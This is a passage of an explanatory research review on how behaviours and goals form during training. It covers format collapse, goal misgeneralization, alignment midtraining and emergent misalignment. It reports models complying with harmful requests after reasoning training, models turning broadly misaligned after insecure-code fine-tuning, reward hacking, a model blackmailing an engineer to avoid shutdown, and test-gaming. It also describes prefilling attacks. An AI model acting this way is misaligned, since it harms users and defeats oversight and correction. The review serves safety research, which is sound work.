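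On one geometry problem, the checkpoint from step 40 repeatedly recognized that it was stuck but never switched to a simpler method, and it ran out of tokens before answering. The checkpoint from step 640 made an arithmetic error, found it by solving the problem a second way, and went back to fix it.

The phase was temporary for this model. A developer who stopped after one pass would have concluded that training on mathematics damages instruction-following, and Ren and colleagues think some earlier studies made this mistake. They cite a related result from *Through the Valley* (2025), in which a small amount of long-reasoning data lengthened answers and lowered mathematics scores, but more data restored the scores.

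Other models didn't fully recover. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved marginally or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long. An 8-billion-parameter Granite model fell from 74.5% to 20.1% in mathematics and then rose to 92.9%, but its instruction-following score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and ended at only 42.3%. Training on short solutions of mixed quality lowered scores, with little or no recovery. With a high, constant learning rate over 16 passes, scores fell again late in training and answers grew longer a second time.

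One side effect lasted after the excessive length went away. Ren and colleagues found that the models complied with harmful requests much more often after training on the long solutions. Remarks justifying compliance, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the same problems without the exploratory reasoning and 6.3% before training. The researchers hypothesize that the model learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and came to treat its own refusal as another obstacle. If so, the side effect is an overapplied strategy.

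### How a reward amplifies one format

In reinforcement learning, a small advantage can compound. Suppose a model solves 30% of its problems by writing code and 70% in prose. Code is right 60% of the time and prose 50%. After each round, the developer keeps the correct answers and trains the model to match their mix of formats. Out of 100 answers, 18 are correct in code and 35 in prose, so code's share rises from 30% to 34%. In general, if $p$ is the share of code and $a$ and $b$ are the two success rates, the new share $p'$ satisfies

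$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of code by 1.2. Code makes up 73% of answers after 10 rounds and 99% after 30, while overall accuracy rises only from 53% to 60%. Common reinforcement learning methods also make wrong answers less likely, which changes the speed of the shift toward code but not its direction.

A format can also spread because it is more common to begin with. Suppose a model writes 70% of its answers in prose and the rest in code, and both formats start out 50% accurate. Each round of training raises a format's accuracy by 2 percentage points times its share of the answers. Prose gets more practice, so it becomes more accurate, and its share grows to about 98% in 20 rounds. Code might have become just as accurate with the same practice.

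### Models that settle on one format

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, tested this with models they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly which formats the models had seen. The pretraining data included mathematical documents and three collections of worked problems. Solutions in TinyGSM are Python functions, those in OpenMathInstruct1 are code between special tags, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are plain language. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

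A model with 150 million parameters switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within the first pass through the problems, when its accuracy also rose the most. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts had declined slightly by the end of fine-tuning.

A format could take over without being the most common or the most accurate at the start. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but TinyGSM took over. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting mix was similar, but OpenMathInstruct1 took over and overall accuracy fell. TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start. A model with 1 billion parameters switched to plain language, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. The simple rule above can't produce that result. Zhao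 and colleagues think that larger models have more capacity to answer correctly in plain language, so that format may have had the most room to improve.

In these runs, the dominance lasted until training ended. A temporary version occurred with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares the rewards of several answers to the same problem. One model was close to settling on plain language when it abruptly switched to TinyGSM. Accuracy collapsed during the switch and then recovered. The model with the doubled OpenMathInstruct1 data had a similar collapse but didn't recover.

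Developers can limit one format's spread with a KL penalty, which penalizes changes from the model's starting probabilities. With a penalty ten times as strong, the small model kept some plain-language answers and ended with about the same accuracy, and training no longer reduced the number of problems it could solve within 64 attempts. Restarting from the original model in each round also helps. Zhao and colleagues did this in a procedure that collects correct answers in rounds, much like the example above, and saw only a mild shift toward one format, though accuracy also improved less.

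### Entropy collapse

A format takeover is one case of entropy collapse, in which a policy loses nearly all its randomness. In the code-and-prose example, the entropy of the choice falls from 0.88 bits to 0.08. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which entropy falls steadily during reinforcement learning on language models. It also cites a study in which rewards unrelated to correctness still amplified behaviors from pretraining.

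Collapse tends to last because the model rarely produces the alternative, as with an agent that takes one action everywhere. If the model samples answers in groups of eight and uses one format 99% of the time, the other format appears in about 8% of groups. At 99.9%, it appears in fewer than 1%.

But low entropy isn't always overapplication. Suppose half of all problems call for one strategy and half for another.

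| Model | Strategy entropy on a single problem | Strategy entropy across all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Uses one strategy for everything | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Uses the right strategy for each problem | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A researcher who samples many answers to each problem and averages their entropies can't tell the last two models apart.

### Choosing a strategy for each problem

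Krishnamurthy and colleagues built a task that separates these cases. Each problem contains a sequence of additions and multiplications on the numbers 0 to 10, with the numbers' names scrambled so that a pretrained model can't rely on familiar arithmetic. The model has to find either the result or, when given the result, the starting number. It can work forward through the steps, which suits the first type of problem, or backward from the end, which suits the second.

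Researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on solutions to short problems, using only forward solutions, only backward solutions, or a random mix of the two. They then ran GRPO on longer problems and measured how accuracy on those problems changed.

| Solutions in fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
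| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both strategies learned within about 40 steps to work forward on one type of problem and backward on the other, and neither strategy spread to both types. Its accuracy within each strategy improved more slowly.

When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, about 90% of the model's solutions came to use it. The model was still matching strategies to problems, though a count of solutions alone could have suggested that one strategy was taking over. Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that the mix of training problems could also explain some reported cases of amplification, such as models that backtrack more after reinforcement learning.

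The results probably differ from those in *Echo Chamber* because the problems differ. Working forward solved 99% of the long problems it suited and 11% of the others, so the reward favored different strategies on different problems. If one format is slightly better on nearly every grade-school word problem, the reward doesn't favor keeping the others. To choose a strategy for each problem, the model must also be able to tell the problem types apart, which was easy here.

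### New strategies that appear late

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw only strategies that the model had already learned in fine-tuning, but Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) saw new ones emerge in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a transformer to rewrite strings with simple rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b", and then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right single symbol. Answers could have at most 256 tokens, which was too few to apply the rules one at a time on the harder problems.

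Early in training, most successful answers applied one rule at a time. From around iteration 5,000, the model increasingly used valid shortcuts that combine several rules. With the rules "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a", for instance, it can turn "bae" directly into "a". Shortcuts became more common than single steps around iteration 12,500, so a run that stopped earlier would have ended with single steps still dominant. By the end of training, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier.

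Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterward, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Each group had only 16 problems, and 1,024 failures don't prove that a solution had zero probability, but the model could not find these solutions in practice before training.

Training only on successful answers worked faster at first and then leveled off. Those answers often contained invalid shortcuts alongside the useful steps, and the model learned both. GRPO also uses the failures. If $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and a shortcut occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures, the push toward that shortcut is proportional to

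$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut occurs in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO discourages it. Training on the successes alone would reinforce it.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits. The model learned compressed solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 earlier attempts, and it could apply them to new variables. These solutions still combine steps the models already knew, so the disagreement with Krishnamurthy and colleagues is partly about what counts as new. It may also be about the length of training. Their runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, while the rewriting model's shortcuts had barely begun to spread after several thousand,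 though step counts from different setups aren't directly comparable.

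## What these phases show about how goals and behaviors form

The mouse that Elliott and colleagues trained first moved up or left regardless of what it saw, then headed for the corner, and finally headed for the cheese. A mouse with no goals could make these moves, but they can also naturally be described as an agent changing its goals. If that description is right, such phases might show how more capable systems come to have lasting goals, including ones nobody intended.

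### Habits, heuristics and goals

An output habit is a response that hardly depends on the situation, such as moving up or left at random. A heuristic links particular cues in the situation directly to particular responses. An agent has a goal, at least in a behavioral sense, if it keeps bringing about the same outcome by different means as circumstances change.

The corner policy could be a heuristic or a goal. In an open square, the rule "go up until you reach the wall and left until you reach the wall" leads to the corner as reliably as any plan for getting there. Elliott and colleagues' grid had no barriers. A barrier across the usual route would distinguish a heuristic from a goal, because an agent following the rule would get stuck, while one seeking the corner would go around.

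Varied routes alone don't show which goal an agent has. If the cheese is always in the corner, an agent that gets there through any maze could be seeking the cheese or the corner. Researchers therefore also need to test the agent in situations that separate the reward from the suspected proxy goal, an aim that earned reward in training but differs from the intended one.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a formal test. For an agent's path $\tau$ through an environment, they compare two probabilities:

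$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, averaged over possible goals. The second is its probability under a fixed rule $d$ for choosing actions, called a device. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each goal or device is beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in a new environment, the agent earns little reward but the first probability is higher on average than the second, meaning the agent is still competent but is pursuing the wrong goal.

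In a small gridworld, the test put the probability of being goal-directed at over 99.9% for a policy that went to the reward's old location and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. But the researchers had to list the possible goals in advance, one for each square, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. A high score also shows only that a goal describes the path well, and the network may not contain anything that represents that goal.

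### An agent that passes the coin

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines goal misspecification as a developer or user giving a model an imperfect stand-in for the intended goal. In goal misgeneralization, the reward may be correct, but the model learns the wrong goal from it.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally went past it to the end of the level. (They still missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence.)

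The agents could have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it continued through. But the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. A single agent had therefore learned two different proxies, and it is not obvious which should count as its goal.

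Moving right is also weak evidence of a goal, since the heuristic "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce the same behavior. The maze experiments are better evidence. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, then moved the cheese. The agent still went to the corner, even though reaching it no longer earned a reward. Each maze was different, so the agent had to take different routes to get there.

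In another game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

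These experiments tested finished agents. There are at least four views about how such behaviors form and whether they last:

- Simple aims come first, and training replaces them when they cost enough reward.
- Early habits shape what a model learns later.
- Behavior never fully settles, so it depends on when training stops.
- A trait spreads because many behaviors share one internal representation.

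More than one of these could be true.

### When a proxy goal costs too much

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxy goals when these are easier to learn than the intended goal, because they depend on simpler features or offer more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about things like food and love.

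Whether training removes a proxy goal depends on how much reward the agent loses by pursuing it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) analyzes two kinds of training levels. In most levels, the best way to pursue the proxy is also a best way to pursue the true goal. In the remaining fraction $\alpha$, pursuing the proxy can reduce reward. If the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training usually stops at a policy that is only within some $\varepsilon$ of the best, so when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at one that pursues the proxy.

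Suppose the proxy has a regret of 0.6 in 1% of levels, or 0.006 on average. The regret formula from the gridworld study gives a rough estimate of how long such a proxy could last. If the intended goal has a complexity coefficient 200 higher, about the difference between the corner and cheese policies, an idealized Bayesian learner switches to it after about 430,000 episodes. If the proxy's average regret is ten times as large, the switch comes after about 35,000. If no level distinguishes the proxy from the goal, the proxy has no regret, and further training does not push the agent to drop it.

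Experiments support this idea. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) includes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to find coins everywhere. The maze agents were harder to correct and kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

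Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose deliberately increasing the reward the agent loses by following the proxy. In their method, a second program looks for levels where the agent has the most regret and trains it on those. In the example above, this would raise the loss from 0.006 to 0.6. They prove that an ideal version of the method prevents goal misgeneralization on the levels it can choose from. In their gridworld experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training on randomly chosen levels, but they sometimes failed. The approach assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

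All of this is good evidence that the amount of reward an agent loses by pursuing a proxy affects which goal it ends up with. It is weaker evidence that an agent first has a simple goal and then replaces it. The CoinRun and maze studies compared separately trained agents, not successive checkpoints of the same one. Elliott and colleagues did follow single agents over time, but their open grid can't show that the early policies were goals.

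### Do early habits shape later learning?

According to shard theory, an informal hypothesis about how training produces values, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, in the kind of situation where they were active. An agent would then have many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, instead of one overall goal. Early shards would matter most because they affect what the agent does next, and therefore what it gets rewarded for. For example, an agent that already tends to go right would get most of its practice on the right.

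A related idea from biology is the critical period, a stretch of early development in which experience has effects that later experience can't easily undo.

Reinforcement learning provides some support for both ideas. Early training held back both the agent in the two-context example and the simulated robot with primacy bias. But neither case shows an early goal that survived, since the agent eventually learned both skills and the robot had lost some of its ability to learn.

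Language models allow a more direct test, because developers can train two models on different documents and then give both the same later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) did this with synthetic documents about a Model Spec, which describes how a model should behave. The models were trained on these documents after pretraining and before alignment fine-tuning, which trains a model to behave as its developers intend. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec their documents described.

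In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which explains how Claude should act and why. The resulting improvements in behavior also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose a well-behaved action and another on 230,000 about AIs that choose a harmful one. They left the third copy out of this stage, then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

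| Type of test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions similar to the documents | The copy with good examples did best, and the copy with harmful examples did worst |
| Conversations | The two copies with extra documents behaved similarly on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third |
| Tasks carried out by the model as an agent | No significant difference on average |

On one conversation test, the copy with harmful examples behaved better than the one with good examples. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may have made the subject more salient, regardless of which action the AIs in the documents chose.

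In their studies, Anthropic rewarded harmless behavior in later training, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. This difference may help explain the results, since an early influence may last mainly when later training supports it. This is only a guess, because the documents, models and tests also differed.

None of these studies tests shard theory's specific claim that early behavior determines later goals by changing what an agent experiences. Testing it would require training agents on the same tasks in different orders. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this kind of question by trying to predict an agent's behavior in new environments from its training pipeline. It covers over 100 pipelines, each tested in more than 250 such environments.

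### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns something narrow and harmful and then behaves badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result and tested 12 open models. One of their prompts was the unfinished sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while a copy trained on insecure code wrote about murdering the person.

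Schreiber and Goldstein defined emergent misalignment as a significant difference between copies of a model trained on secure code and copies trained on insecure code. Only two of the 12 models showed it with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it with one seed.

They also tested checkpoints during fine-tuning, which lasted about 40 steps. For each affected run, they looked for the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the copy trained on secure code, then measured how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned by then.

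| Model and run | Last checkpoint without significant misalignment | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | step 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | step 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | step 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | step 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | step 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | step 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | step 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before broad misalignment became detectable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) similarly reports that insecure code appeared slightly before broader problems. It also reports that misalignment appeared after far fewer training steps with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning.

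Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training past the point where a model has learned its task, and that stopping early avoids it. The advice is useful, but a checkpoint with no statistically significant increase in misalignment could still have a small one. In the run they plot, the first with DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment stayed near zero until step 8 and then rose sharply, so the significance threshold doesn't fully explain the delay there. Stopping early worked less well for medical fine-tuning, where it avoided the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

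In most of these phases, such as when a model predicts word frequencies or copies the wrong name, the model uses a crude pattern first and learns the exceptions later. Here the model learns the narrow task first and then applies something like it too widely. Nothing in these runs suggests that more of the same training would end the problem.

### Is there a sudden change of character?

Some researchers describe emergent misalignment as a phase transition, in which a model's parameters and behavior change abruptly together. Turner and colleagues reported such a transition in 2025 after training a very small set of parameters added to a frozen model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce it in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with risky financial advice as the training data.

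To detect a turn in the path of the added parameters $v$, they compared the directions from step $t$ to the points five steps before and after it:

$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t\big)$$

A measure of how the parameters change direction during training is −1 if they keep moving in a straight line and 1 if they turn around and go back. It spiked around step 200 when the model was first trained on risky advice. It did not spike in later phases, even though the model's behavior changed again when training switched to safe advice, so it was not a reliable sign of a change in behavior.

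Rao and colleagues also found that the model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice and then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. The apparent change in the model's values was largely a response to the length of its training answers, much as a model can overapply a format during fine-tuning.

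### One representation or several?

The most popular explanation for emergent misalignment is that many kinds of bad behavior depend on the same internal representation, such as a general "bad persona", so training on insecure code strengthens that representation and produces the other behaviors too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, made models more broadly misaligned even when the tasks were harmless. The explanation would predict this if cheating on a test and harming a user belong to the same persona.

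Several results support a shared representation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that retraining a misaligned model on correct code reduced the activity of the internal features that contributed most to its misalignment. The main misalignment score recovered within 35 steps, but some other measures took much longer, which is a little surprising if one representation controls them all.

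Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared a model's internal activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on unrelated test prompts. The researchers could also predict how well aligned a model would be on particular test prompts from its activations before this harmful training, so part of the pattern was already present.

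Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also come to favor similar answers. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice answered each of 168 prompts outside their training domains eight times. Their answers were misaligned 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. The researchers then took 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers from the medical model. Financial training increased the relative probability of the misaligned answer in all 50 pairs, and sports training did so in 49. This is better evidence of a shared tendency than of a shared mechanism, because different circuits could favor the same answers and the pairs all came from one model.

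Other results suggest that a single representation isn't enough to explain the behavior. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized changes to internal features linked to misalignment. This worked for one pass through the training data, but misalignment returned when training continued. The model may have found another route to the same behavior, or the penalty may have been too weak to hold the features in place.

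The same training method can also reduce one kind of misbehavior and increase another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested several methods of making already misaligned models more consistent, most of which train on labels that the method itself produces. Two of the methods reduced emergent misalignment in about three-quarters of runs. But every method increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs. If a single "bad persona" controlled all misbehavior, we would expect these traits to change together more often. The results make that explanation less likely, though they aren't a direct test, because different models may have had different faults to begin with.

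### The same fine-tuning from different checkpoints

Pretraining checkpoints can respond very differently to the same fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned many checkpoints of Olmo 3 on insecure code, then measured the probability each assigned to misaligned answers. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

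This seems to support the view that behavior never fully settles, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the representations behind emergent misalignment may break and recover during pretraining. But Olmo 3 has at most 32 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect from insecure code in models below 200 billion. The true effect in Olmo 3 may be close to zero, and if so, modest fluctuations would change its sign. Repeating the test with medical or financial advice, which has stronger effects on small models, would help resolve this.

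In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues used their prompted tests of shallow and general answers to choose two checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They gave both the same further training.

| Further training | Test | 4.5 trillion tokens | 4.9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Graduate-level science questions | 36.3% | 29.8% |
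| 49,000 general and 1,000 safety examples | Resistance to prefilling attacks | 53% | 21% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer, and the model has to stop instead of completing it. The earlier checkpoint also generalized better than several nearby checkpoints and the final pretraining checkpoint. Later checkpoints did better on tasks like those in their fine-tuning data.

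The prompted tests identified the better checkpoint, which is impressive because they contained no graduate-level science questions or attacks. But two checkpoints chosen for their extreme scores are limited evidence. If the result holds more widely, developers who always fine-tune the last checkpoint may be losing some safety without noticing, because ordinary test scores hardly change.

Some evidence also suggests that behavior can settle. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of documents and high-quality examples did not fade during reinforcement learning, and alignment continued to improve.

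### How far alignment training generalizes

Developers would like good behavior to spread as readily as bad behavior sometimes does. Kutasov and colleagues studied this using fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time of Claude 4, most of Anthropic's training in harmless behavior used ordinary conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think the models had not learned how to behave as agents with tools, so they fell back on expectations from pretraining, including stories about dangerous AIs.

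Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This reduced the misbehavior rate only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

A very different dataset, in which users faced the dilemmas and the AI advised them, worked equally well. It needed only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the dataset in which the AI faced the dilemmas itself, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

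Training directly on test-like dilemmas can teach a model to pass the test without improving its behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

The better methods have limits too. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards, and their tests cover only a limited set of situations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. So within the same company, some training has generalized surprisingly far, but researchers still can't rely on training to generalize.

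It is also unclear whether these tests measure the model's own goals. The dilemmas often give the model a strong goal in its instructions, such as serving American interests, so a model that resorts to blackmail may be using harmful means to pursue a goal that came from the prompt. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. A goal that was part of the model itself should not depend so much on the name. The result fits better with the idea that the model plays different characters and that training mostly improved the one called Claude.

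### From circuits to goals

Research on small circuits has gone much further than research on goals. In the naming task, Dahiya and Blondin traced a preference for the wrong name partly to particular attention heads, and reversed it on most prompts by transplanting one head from a later checkpoint. In the studies of proxy goals, Langosco and colleagues compared the agent's actions with its critic's estimates, and Elliott and colleagues measured the complexity of whole policies. Neither study identified a part of the network that represents the coin, the corner or the cheese as something to pursue.

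The naming task also requires only one choice between two words, while an agent with a goal has to coordinate many actions and change its plan when something gets in the way. The circuit with the most influence on the next word might be a building block of such an agent, or it might be one of many heuristics whose combined effect merely looks like a goal. Evidence that simple circuits develop before complicated ones therefore doesn't show that simple goals also develop first.

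A better test would combine the two lines of research. Researchers could train an agent in mazes where the cheese is usually in one corner and save checkpoints as it changes from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese. They could then copy parts of a later checkpoint into an earlier one and test the resulting agent in unfamiliar mazes with barriers across the usual routes. If copying one part made the agent find the cheese by new routes without changing how well it navigates, the network would probably have a separate representation of its goal. If each copied part changed only a few turns, the corner "goal" would look more like a collection of heuristics.
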